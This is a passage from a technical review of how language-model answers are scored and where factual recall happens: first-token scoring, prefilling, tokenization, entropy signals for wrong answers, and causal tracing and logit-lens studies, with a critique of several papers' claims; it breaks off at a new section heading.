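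A first-token test can give the wrong answer even when the reply starts with an answer letter. In one example, a reply begins "A possible answer could be C", and the test would record the choice as A.

To fix this, they prefill the reply with a generic opening that contains no part of the answer, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ", and score the letters that follow. With this opening, Llama 3.1 8B put a letter first on 99.3% of MMLU questions, but Phi-4 still did so on only 41.2%. The opening ends in a space, which lowered scores in *Mind the Gap*, so moving the space might help further.

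The effect on accuracy varied widely. Ranking only the letters raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1%, but Qwen-2-7B's only from 68.9% to 69.1%. The average gain over the 14 benchmarks ranged from 1.8 points for one model to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy fell in a few cases. Gemma-7B's, for example, dropped from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test about moral choices.

Putting an instruction in the prompt was less reliable than prefilling. Asking Gemma-2-9B to answer only with one of the options raised its MMLU score to 70.2%, almost as much as prefilling did. But the same instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of easy science questions from 90.2% to 78.7%, while prefilling raised it to 94.7%.

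Having an opening mattered more than how it was worded. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.9% on MMLU across ten different openings, compared with 68.4% with the default opening and 63.1% with no opening.

One drawback of prefilling is that the model can't reason before answering. Cappelletti and colleagues compared prefilled scores with scores from free replies, which another model had matched to the answer options. The prefilled scores were often as high or higher, but free replies graded by a large Llama model did noticeably better on a mathematics test and a set of hard science questions. The researchers treat free replies as the standard that prefilling should approximate. A higher prefilled score is therefore a mismatch with that standard, so either the grader misread some replies or prefilling changed some answers.

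*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes failing to start an answer, which is a format problem, from choosing the wrong candidate. Prefilling the response with "my answer is:" directly addresses the format problem. If the model still prefers a wrong option after that text, prefilling makes the error easier to read but does not correct it.

Guo and colleagues found the format problem in a newer setting. They showed models a short note and a multiple-choice question, and asked how many of 100 readers who had only the note would answer correctly. The models were allowed to answer 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. But the multiple-choice question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the three Qwen3 models nearly always followed that instruction first. In one case the model wrote "A" and then "50". The software read the forecast at the position of the "A", where "A"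 had a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers together had about five in a trillion.

Scaling those tiny probabilities to add up to 1 produced forecasts that looked normal but were no better than guessing at predicting whether the reader would be correct, with an average AUROC of 0.49. Prefilling "Out of 100 such readers, about " raised the AUROC to 0.62, but the forecasts still had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.

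The ranking of the options can still be useful even when the model gives them all low probability. Guo and colleagues also tested a common method in which a model judges whether its own answer is true. The prompt offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the software reads the probability of "True", although the Qwen3 models were about to write a label or an option letter instead. On TriviaQA, a set of open questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.47. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised it to 0.86, close to the 0.87 from reading the labels after a prefilled opening.

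Cappelletti and colleagues found the same contrast. On a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave an answer letter the highest probability only 2.4% of the time, yet ranking the letters against each other gave 97.1% accuracy. Gemma-2-9B never gave a letter the highest probability on the same questions, and ranking gave 31.8% accuracy. A tester can therefore use the total probability of the options to detect that something else comes first, but has to check the accuracy of the ranking separately.

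Results from a newer model show that the probability of a first token can be a poor guide to whether the full answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned version gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995, but when the researchers forced it to begin with other likely tokens, its complete solutions were correct almost as often. In the base version, less probable first tokens led to fewer correct solutions.

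Testers can get token probabilities from some commercial models but not others. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, could get probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, but none from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the two reasoning models it used. When probabilities are unavailable, testers have to rely on the written answer.

### The same question cut into different tokens

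The experiments above change how researchers read the answer. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, instead changed how the model receives the question. They kept every character the same but cut the text into smaller tokens than the tokenizer normally uses. In one version they chose the cuts at random, and in the other they made every character a separate token. The models had not been trained on text cut this way.

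The model then wrote its answer freely. The experiment tests whether a failure to answer might come from the form of the question. Because the model normally used standard tokens, the experiment does not test unusual spellings of the answer, such as those a full sequence probability would have to include.

WikidataQA, a set of short factual questions, gives the most relevant results. Accuracy, in percent, was:

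| Model | Standard tokens | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.6 | 66.2 | 60.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.2 | 44.4 | 41.0 |

Qwen and OLMo are 8 points apart with standard tokens and 31 points apart with single characters. Each model's parameters were the same in every condition, so the extra gap must come from how well each model can use its stored facts when the question is in an unfamiliar form, not from OLMo having stored fewer facts.

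Standard tokens are not always best, either. Llama 3.1 normally splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as commas do. Accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, which shows that the ordinary score had greatly understated what the model could do.

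### Which score reflects knowledge

Each comparison uses the same model and questions and changes only the scoring method, so any difference in score must come from the method. This is strong evidence against treating any one score as a direct measure of what a model knows. But the comparisons can't show which score measures that knowledge more accurately, because the gold answers show only which method marks more answers correct.

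A higher score is not necessarily a better measure of what a model knows. A written answer may be right because the model worked it out while writing, which is useful but different from recalling a fact. Written answers can also understate knowledge. The Llama 2 model that refused all the moral questions may have been able to answer some of them. Grading adds further uncertainty. The two papers by Wang's group report the same first-token MMLU score for this model, but written scores of 41.0% and 43.1%.

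A score that changes when only the presentation changes must be measuring something besides knowledge. A stable score is less informative, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (2025) found that superficial features of the options influenced scores based on the probability of the full answer text, with or without a correction for length, so scoring every token does not remove the problem.

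The written answer is the better measure of how a chat system will behave, because it is what users receive. A claim about stored knowledge needs further evidence, such as whether the model gives the same fact when asked in another way.

### The case for scoring base models by probability

The argument for reading written answers is weaker for base models, which may continue a question instead of answering it. *Look at the Text* argues for written answers but accepts that ranking the options made sense for early base models such as GPT-3, because their text was often impossible to interpret.

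The same problem affects recent studies. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) left base models out of their tests of long written answers because the models did not follow the task well enough, but included them when scoring option letters. Their prompts contained three solved examples, and for each model they chose whichever of four prompts put the most probability on the letters.

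Base models can also write nonsense in response to a question they partly understand. When Zheng and colleagues gave them questions split into single-character tokens, the models seemed to treat the odd tokens as spelling mistakes and imitate them. One model, asked for a recipe by someone who liked having guests, began its reply with "I aam glade tio hear". A grader would probably fail that reply, although it shows some grasp of the request.

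Base models' probabilities are often more informative than those of instruction-tuned models, too. With the space included, *Mind the Gap* reports a calibration error of 1.74 points for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 20.36 for the instruction-tuned version. Müller and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right, so their confidence hardly varied between questions.

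Probability scoring still requires the base model to understand the format. GPT-Neo 2.7B, a base model from 2021, scored about 24% on MMLU in *Mind the Gap*, no better than guessing. A tester can't tell from that score alone whether the model lacked the facts or failed to connect the letters with the options.

If a tester scores a base model by probability and an instruction-tuned model by the text it writes, the difference between their scores combines the effects of training and scoring method. For Gemma-7B-Inst, changing only the scoring method changed the MMLU score by 20 points, a difference that a tester could easily mistake for knowledge gained in training.

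## The output distribution at the moment an answer begins

Changing the scoring method shows how much a result depends on which token the tester reads, but not where in a reply an error starts. To study that, researchers let a model write as usual and record its next-token probabilities at every step. They have good evidence that a model is unusually uncertain at the first token of a wrong answer, but weaker evidence that the correct answer was often a strong candidate at that point.

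### Uncertainty at the start of a false statement

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied replies from RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators marked the false passages. The models wrote these replies from documents in the prompt, so a passage counts as false if it contradicts the documents or adds something they don't support. Snel and Oh recomputed the logits for four older chat models, three sizes of Llama 2 and one Mistral. Each model's replies contained between 1,395 and 1,953 false passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

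They then measured how well entropy separates false tokens from all the others. The AUROC was close to 0.8 in all four models for the first token of a false passage, but barely above chance for later tokens. A model that has begun a false name or date usually completes it about as confidently as it writes true text.

The result holds on average but varies widely between replies. The comparison also favors the first token, because the unmarked tokens include many word endings and function words that are easy to predict. The first token of a true name can also be hard to predict.

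Entropy did much worse in a test on biographies. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) divided 157 biographies by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place name, and labelled each one true or false. Llama 3 8B's entropy, averaged over the tokens of each unit, separated false units from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.57. At the best threshold it caught 86% of the false units, but only 17% of the units it flagged were false, compared with 15% of all units. Averaging entropy probably lowered the score by mixing the informative first token with later ones, and so, probably, did computing it on text that a different model had written.

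The signal is clearer for short answers to closed-book questions. Sok and colleagues found that, in all 16 models they tested, first-token entropy predicted whether the answer was correct, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.83. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, it predicted correctness nearly as well as the average entropy of the whole answer, and much better than the entropy of the second or third token alone.

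Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, compared first-token entropy with a more compute-intensive method, which samples ten extra replies and checks how many agree in meaning with the original. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two data sets. To find where the answer began, their software skipped spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". First-token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for the sampling method, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the six comparisons. They warn that entropy can't reliably detect errors a model makes with high confidence.

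### Errors with probability on the correct answer

High entropy means that a model has several likely ways to begin an answer, but not that any of them leads to the correct one. Yeom and colleagues used first-token mass to test whether one does. They studied nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and their matching base models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model used greedy decoding to answer 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches with short answers.

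Each question had a list of acceptable first tokens, usually 12 to 20 of them. These came from six variants of every alias the data set gave for that question. The variants differed in capitalization and in whether they began with a space. An answer counted as wrong if it contained none of the aliases.

They define the commitment step as the position in the text where the answer begins. For instruction-tuned models told to answer briefly, they treat the first token of the reply as this position. They did not test whether the answer was already fixed before this step or could still change after it.

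A wrong answer counts as a "commitment failure" if the first-token mass of the correct answer was at least 0.2. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with mass of at least 0.2 | Of those, answers that began with an unacceptable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2,671 | 466 (17%) | 97 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2,262 | 589 (26%) | 128 |
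| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,054 | 577 (28%) | 157 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 |

In 16% to 47% of these models' errors, the correct answer had substantial probability, and this share rises with model size. The 0.2 threshold for "substantial" is somewhat arbitrary, as the paper says, but the trend does not depend on it. For the largest Llama model, the share falls from 54% to 37% as the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but it is higher than for the smaller models at every threshold.

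### Split probability and stronger wrong tokens

The paper's main example is the Saint Basil's Cathedral question, where the model chose the wrong opening token, "Mos", with probability 0.312, although the acceptable tokens had a combined probability of 0.501, mainly from "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). "C" could begin many other names, but the acceptable tokens would still total 0.370 without it, more than "Mos".

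The cathedral example is unusual. To see how often splitting causes errors, Yeom and colleagues looked at the failures that began with an unacceptable token and divided that token's probability by the total probability of the acceptable first tokens. For the cathedral, the ratio is 0.312 / 0.501, or about 0.62. A ratio above 1 means the wrong token was more probable than all the acceptable tokens combined, so splitting did not cause the error. The median was above 1 in every instruction-tuned model, rising from 1.13 to 1.45 in the Llama family and reaching 1.65 in Qwen2.5 72B.

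In the largest instruction-tuned models, the correct answer's probability was hardly split between tokens. A single acceptable token typically had 99% or more of that probability, and the model chose a wrong token that was more probable. Splitting was more common in base models. In the Llama base models, the leading acceptable token typically had 66% to 81% of the correct answer's probability.

Yeom and colleagues also tried a decoding rule that pools similar tokens before choosing the most probable group. It corrected only 1.8% and 2.4% of the first-token failures in the two largest instruction-tuned models, and 6.7% and 5.7% in the matching base models.

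These results weaken one of the paper's other claims, that wrong answers differ from right ones mainly in how the correct answer's probability is distributed. The claim rests on a comparison within Qwen3.5 9B between first-token failures and correct answers, all with a mass of at least 0.2. The most probable acceptable token averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. But an appendix reports that the total mass also differed, at about 0.26 and 0.79, so the failures differed mainly in having less probability on the correct answer. The definition of a first-token failure also guarantees some difference, because every acceptable token must be less probable than the wrong one.

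### Base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning made the wrong tokens more probable. In first-token failures, the average probability of the chosen token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In most base models, it stayed near 0.3 at every size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning sharpens a model's choice of answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

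The share of commitment failures also rises with size in the Llama base models, from 18% to 40%, so instruction tuning does not explain the rise. For Qwen2.5 72B, the share is 42% in the base version and 41% in the instruction-tuned version. The versions differ at higher thresholds. With a threshold of 0.4, the share for Llama 3.1 70B is 20% before instruction tuning and 37% after. Instruction tuning therefore seems to concentrate the probability more than it changes how often these failures occur.

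The small Qwen base models are of little use for this comparison. The 2B and 4B versions put 93% to 99% of their first-token probability on line breaks, leaving almost none for any answer. Their commitment-failure rates of 1% and 2% therefore reflect formatting rather than factual knowledge.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar contrast using complete answers. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. This avoids both prefix ambiguity and split probability. When base models answered without reasoning first, their confidence closely matched their accuracy, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

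The kind of instruction tuning seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version trained only to imitate example replies was better calibrated than the one trained further on which of two replies people preferred. Yeom and colleagues did not separate these stages, so their results can't show which stage makes wrong tokens more probable.

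### Whose probability is it?

The larger problem with the headline figure is that about 80% of the commitment failures begin with an acceptable token. For example, the model writes "Adam", which begins the correct answer "Adam Smith", but continues with "Lambert". For Llama 3.1 70B, 780 of the 1,659 answers that the researchers marked wrong meet the threshold. Of those 780, only 170 begin with a wrong token, and the other 610 begin with an acceptable one.

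The probability on these first tokens is only an upper limit on the probability of the correct answers that begin with them, because wrong answers can begin with the same tokens. In these 610 cases, some or all of that probability may have belonged to the wrong answer.

Even a very high mass does not rule this out. In the paper's figures, Qwen3.5 9B got about 31% of questions wrong when the correct answer's mass was 0.8 or more. In those cases the unacceptable tokens together had at most 0.2, so one of them could have been the most likely token only if the correct answer's probability was split across many tokens. Nearly all of these errors must therefore have begun with an acceptable token. Mass also predicted correctness less well as the instruction-tuned Llama models got larger, with its AUROC falling from 0.935 at 1B to 0.816 at 70B.

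Yeom and colleagues list this problem among their paper's limitations. When they analyze why models choose wrong tokens, they include only failures that begin with a wrong token. They do not apply this restriction to their headline range of 16% to 47%.

Some of the wrong answers that began acceptably, such as "Adam Lambert", depart from every alias at the second token. Others match an alias for the first two tokens and diverge later. Those that diverged later made up 77% of these failures in Qwen2.5 72B and 83% in Llama 3.1 70B, both instruction-tuned.

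When the second token matched no alias, its entropy was low, averaging 0.43 in Qwen2.5 72B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 70B. With an entropy of 0.43, the most probable token must have a probability of at least 0.65. That token was wrong, so at most 35% of the first token's probability could lead to the correct answer. If the first token had a probability of 0.2, at most 0.07 could lead to the correct answer, well below the threshold for a commitment failure.

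When the first two tokens matched an alias, the average entropy at the second token was even lower, at 0.05 and 0.10. The paper interprets this as early commitment to a whole phrase, which is plausible, but the measurement shows only that the second token was nearly certain. The answers diverged later, and the paper does not report the probabilities at that point. Two tokens may also cover very little of an answer, such as a first name that the tokenizer splits in two.

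Some of these answers may have been correct. The paper's example of an answer that diverges later is "George Washington Carver" in place of George Washington, but its marking rule would count that reply as correct because it contains "George Washington". The actual cases must be of other kinds, and they could include correct answers in a shorter or unlisted wording. Such answers would usually begin with an acceptable token, so they would inflate the headline figure.

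Strict marking may have lowered the accuracy that Yeom and colleagues measured. They reported that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B answered 44.7% of their questions correctly. In a later study, Sok and colleagues, an overlapping team, used another language model as the grader and reported 91% for the same model on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open. The prompts and selections of questions also differed, so marking may not explain the whole gap.

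Sok and colleagues found that the first token of the gold answer was the model's top choice in only 7.4% of errors, averaged over 16 models. In Yeom and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 70B, 37% of errors began with an acceptable token. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Sok and colleagues counted only the first token of the main gold answer and included many smaller models.

A more direct test would sample many complete replies to each question and count how often they are correct. Yeom and colleagues used only greedy decoding and suggested sampling as a next step.

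### What remains of the scale trend

The failures that begin with an unacceptable token are better evidence, because the probability on the acceptable tokens cannot come from the wrong answer. Their share of all errors also rises with model size, from 3.3% to 10.2% in the instruction-tuned Llama models and from 2.9% to 6.0% in the Qwen models. Some of the probability on the acceptable tokens could still belong to a third answer that begins the same way as the correct one.

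The trend is therefore real but much smaller than the headline suggests, and part of it comes from the drop in total errors. Between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, these failures fell from 178 to 170, and their share of all errors rose only because other errors fell more sharply, bringing the total down from 2,018 to 1,659.

The paper also concludes that larger models "misfire more often on what they know". Its own counts point the other way if a mass of at least 0.2 is the sign of knowledge. The table below shows what happened on the questions that met this threshold:

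| Instruction-tuned model | Questions with mass of at least 0.2 | Answered wrongly | Began with an unacceptable token and answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 655 | 69% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,821 | 43% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 804 | 50% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2,068 | 38% | 8% |

When the correct answer had substantial first-token mass, the largest models were more likely than the smallest to give it. Commitment failures still make up a larger share of the largest models' errors, because these models make fewer errors overall and because the correct answer reaches the first-token mass threshold on many more of their questions.

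Sok and colleagues' results also give little sign that larger models are more likely to have a correct first token among their top candidates when they answer wrongly. They took the most probable first tokens, up to 95% of the total probability, and checked whether any could begin the gold answer. At least one could in 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and 41% of the 70B model's. Finding out what happens when the model is given the right token requires an intervention.

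### Entropy and the position of the answer

When a model answers in a full sentence, the answer itself may begin several tokens in, so a tester first has to find it. One idea is to look for peaks in entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in written reasoning have low entropy, especially word endings and parts of formulas. It calls the minority with high entropy "forking tokens", because they often lead to different lines of reasoning, and sets the cutoff at the top 20%.

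Yeom and colleagues give an example of two such peaks in one reply. The first comes where the model settles on Britain as the subject, and the second where it begins the name "Nicola". The tokens between them are nearly certain.

One test of whether the highest entropy peak usually marks the answer used 500 replies that Qwen3.5 9B wrote in complete sentences, with the answer in each located by hand. On average, entropy was highest where the answer began, for both correct and wrong answers. But in individual replies, the highest peak fell on the answer's first token only 20% of the time, and within one token of it 32% of the time. A model can be uncertain about how to phrase a sentence even if all the likely phrasings lead to the same answer. It can also be nearly certain of an answer when it begins to write it.

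High entropy may be more useful as a sign that a question is difficult. *EAGer* (2025) recorded the highest entropy values in each of several reasoning attempts and compared them with how often the model solved the problem. The correlation was about −0.55, so the model tended to fail more often on problems where entropy peaked higher. This correlation could hold even if the peaks don't occur where the model decides on its answer.

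First-token mass can also be measured inside a sentence, at the token where the answer begins, but Yeom and colleagues report inconsistent results. In the main text, the mass on the correct answer averages 0.92 when the model is right and 0.77 when it is wrong. In an appendix, using the same model and the same kind of prompt, they report that the mass is near zero throughout the wrong replies. For the appendix, they also kept only replies that clearly name a single answer, but they do not explain the discrepancy. The 0.77 average would suggest that most errors in full sentences come with high probability on a correct opening, while the appendix result suggests that almost none do.

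## What layer-by-layer studies of factual recall measure

Output probabilities come from the last layer, so they can't show where in the network a model retrieves a fact. To find out, researchers mainly use causal tracing and the logit lens, which turns the hidden state after any layer into token probabilities. The best-known studies using these techniques score a single token of each answer.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information to a position from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, works on each position separately. The layer adds both outputs to the hidden state h that it received:

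h_l = h_(l−1) + attention_l + MLP_l

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the hidden states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. The software runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and should continue with "Seattle". The software stores every hidden state and the probability of the answer.
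2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software puts back the clean hidden state at one position and one layer. The later layers then continue from it.

The effect of restoring a state is the probability of the answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows where restoring the clean state raises the answer's probability most.

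Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI. On average, the noise cut the probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring states near the end of the prompt in the last layers raised it again, as expected so close to the output. Unexpectedly, restoring states at the last token of the subject's name also raised it. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighboring layers at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

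"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLPs in the middle layers recall a subject's properties while the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Some facts did not fit this pattern, such as the location of Mitsubishi Electric, where the important token was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last token, "Electric".

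The paper defines its score as the probability of the answer, but an appendix describes it as the score of "the correct object token". The prompt stops just before the answer and the model outputs probabilities for the next token only, so when a name is several tokens long, the token scored must be the first.

To select facts, the researchers had GPT-2 XL generate a continuation with greedy decoding and kept it if it named the correct answer before any other capitalized word. They used the text up to that name as the prompt, so the prompt already included any introductory words, and the model had already generated the full name. The score was less strict because it used the probability of only one token in the restored run. Suppose restoring a state raises the probability of "Adam" from 0.10 to 0.30, while the probability of "Smith" after "Adam" stays at 0.20. The measured effect is 20 percentage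 points, but the probability of "Adam Smith" rises by only 4.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, converts an earlier hidden state into logits in the same way as the model converts its last one:

logits_l = U × norm(h_l)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step and U is the matrix that gives every vocabulary entry a score. If "Seattle" ranks first after layer 30, it is a readable answer at that layer, whether or not the model writes it.

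Early layers may represent information in a different form from the last one, which can make the lens's output meaningless. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two families of models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one GPT-Neo example it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens adds a trained correction, a matrix A and a vector b, for each layer:

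logits_l = U × norm(A_l × h_l + b_l)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the resulting distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. This makes the readings more reliable, but they are still probabilities of single tokens, so prefix ambiguity affects them too.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used the logit lens to trace factual recall through the layers of GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. They took about 1,200 prompts per model from CounterFact, a data set by Meng and colleagues, and kept only those the model answered correctly. They scored whichever token the model predicted, even if it was only the start of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

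The first experiment stopped the last position of the prompt from attending to the subject in several neighboring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the predicted token by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers.

They then applied the lens at the last token of the subject. In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-ranked tokens were words Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject. Switching off early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%. Finally, they applied the lens to what attention added at the end of the prompt. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the top token in at least one layer matched the model's prediction.

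Geva and colleagues concluded that early MLPs gather many facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in the upper layers extracts the requested one. Meng and colleagues had located the recall in the middle MLPs. The subject's last token is important in both accounts, but they describe only how a model arrives at the first token of a correct answer, not where the rest of a longer name comes from.

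The restriction to one-token answers persists in recent work, including the June 2026 tracing study by Lu and colleagues. The study covered mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs, called experts. In a Qwen3 model, restoring one expert's contribution recovered about half as much of the preference for the true answer as restoring its whole layer. But restoring one expert did not make the true token the most probable one in any of the 128 test cases. Even for one-token answers, a stronger preference for the true answer may not change what the model writes.

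### The case for scoring only the first token

Scoring only the first token of an answer would do little harm if that token usually determined the rest. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, give this as a reason for studying only first tokens, and credit the idea to earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained small models on four-digit addition with wrong sums in 5% of the examples, and the models eventually memorized those wrong sums. When the researchers added the correct first digit to the prompt for one of these examples, the model completed the correct sum almost perfectly. If this were also true of factual questions, first-token accuracy would be close to full-answer accuracy.

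Addition is a favorable case, however. A four-digit sum that begins with 5 could have any of a thousand values, but the numbers in the prompt determine the other three digits, and a model that can add will find them. In a question about an author, the model must recall the stored fact to know that "Smith" should follow "Adam". The paper's second task uses people's names as answers, but the researchers added each name to the vocabulary as a single token, so these answers have no later tokens to test.

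### How the first token differs from later ones

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which each token of a factual answer ranked near the top. The facts came from the MQuAKE data set and had answers of one, two or three tokens. One-token answers reached that rank near layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer reached it near layer 25 in both. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token reached it near layer 27, the second near layer 20 and the third near layer 12.

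A test limited to one-token answers would therefore place recall five to ten layers too early for longer answers. A later layer can still change the ranking, so a token's first appearance in the top ranks does not show that the model has committed to it. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they recorded the last time each token entered the top ranks.

They suggest that the first token of a long answer takes longer because the model also has to anticipate the tokens that follow. But words common enough to have their own token may also appear earlier simply because they are common. The same paper found that very frequent tokens dominate predictions in the early layers. After Pythia's first layer, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first more than 75% of the time, although these tokens made up only about a third of its final predictions. Those ten are words such as "the",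 not names, but a weaker form of the effect could favor common names. The comparison groups facts only by answer length, so it can't separate these explanations.

The main results cover only correct predictions, and the number of prompts differs greatly between positions. For two-token answers, Pythia has 353 prompts for the first token and 2,085 for the second. The researchers therefore seem to have judged each token separately, including the correct first token in the prompt when they tested the second. If so, Pythia would have gotten the first token wrong for most of the facts in the second-token results, and the layers reported for the two positions are averages over largely different facts.

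*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct reason to expect different mechanisms. The researchers trained a small model on several number sequences that interrupted one another, each with its own label. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume that sequence where it had stopped. It learned to predict the second and later items after the label much earlier in training than the first.

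Swapping the label for that of another sequence showed that the model used the label to start a sequence and the preceding numbers to continue it. After the swap, its first prediction followed the wrong sequence, but its later predictions were almost as accurate as before. The researchers also reduced the model to the connections needed for each prediction, keeping 200 of 32,936 for the first item and 40 for the second. The two sets had no connections in common.

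This is recall of something in the prompt, not of a fact stored in the parameters. The researchers looked for the same pattern in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, by having copies saved during its training translate between English and Spanish. When the examples used the uninformative labels "X:" and "Y:", accuracy on the first token of a translation stayed low until it rose abruptly, while accuracy on the second token was higher and rose gradually. With the labels "English:" and "Spanish:", the gap disappeared. The model could start a translation, but with the uninformative labels it had trouble recognizing that it should. The study shows that first and second tokens can depend on separate mechanisms in a small model, but not that they do so when a language model recalls a name.

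### Correct tokens that are not recalled facts

A model can also give a correct one-word answer without recalling the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may know where she was born or only associate her name with Sweden. They examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, the set used in much of the earlier work. The model probably relied on such cues for 510 of them, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that it probably hadn't memorized the fact.

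To separate these cases, they built a collection of examples for each model, called PRISM, with four groups:

- In exact recall, the answer is correct, stays among the model's top three predictions when the question is reworded, concerns a well-known subject and has no obvious cue in the prompt.
- In the heuristics group, the model gives a stable answer about an invented person, so it must rely on cues such as the form of the name.
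- In guesswork, the answer is of the right type, such as a city, but changes with the wording.
- Generic text consists of ordinary sentences from Wikipedia whose next word is not a fact.

They then repeated causal tracing on 1,000 examples from each group. In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle MLPs at the subject's last token. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristics no single place stood out. A mixture of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork, about a third each, reproduced the original pattern, although the heuristics and guesswork examples did not show it on their own.

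This supports the conclusion of Meng and colleagues for facts that a model has memorized, but it also shows that an average over correct answers can hide other routes to the same token. Saynova and colleagues do not claim this proves that the earlier results came from a mixture, and they acknowledge that their filters miss some cues. Their exact-recall group for GPT-2 XL contains 1,322 prompts but only 191 different facts. PRISM addresses guessing, but its prompts still expect the answer as the next token, so it does not address answer length.

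The lens can also mislead when a question has several correct answers. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked a Llama chat model and a Mistral chat model to name three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. They used only cases where all three answers were correct, and scored the first token of each answer. At every step, MLPs from the middle layers onward raised the scores of all three answers, including those the model had already given. From about layer 28, attention and MLPs lowered the scores of the answers already given.

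An answer can therefore be readable in a middle layer when the model is not about to write it. A researcher who stopped at that layer could mistake an answer the model has already given for the next one. Two answers can also share a first token. If a model lists San Francisco and then San Diego, lowering the score of "San" to avoid repeating San Francisco would also lower the score of San Diego. The paper concludes that models promote all possible answers, but it tracked only the three that each model gave.

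### Hidden states that group by answer

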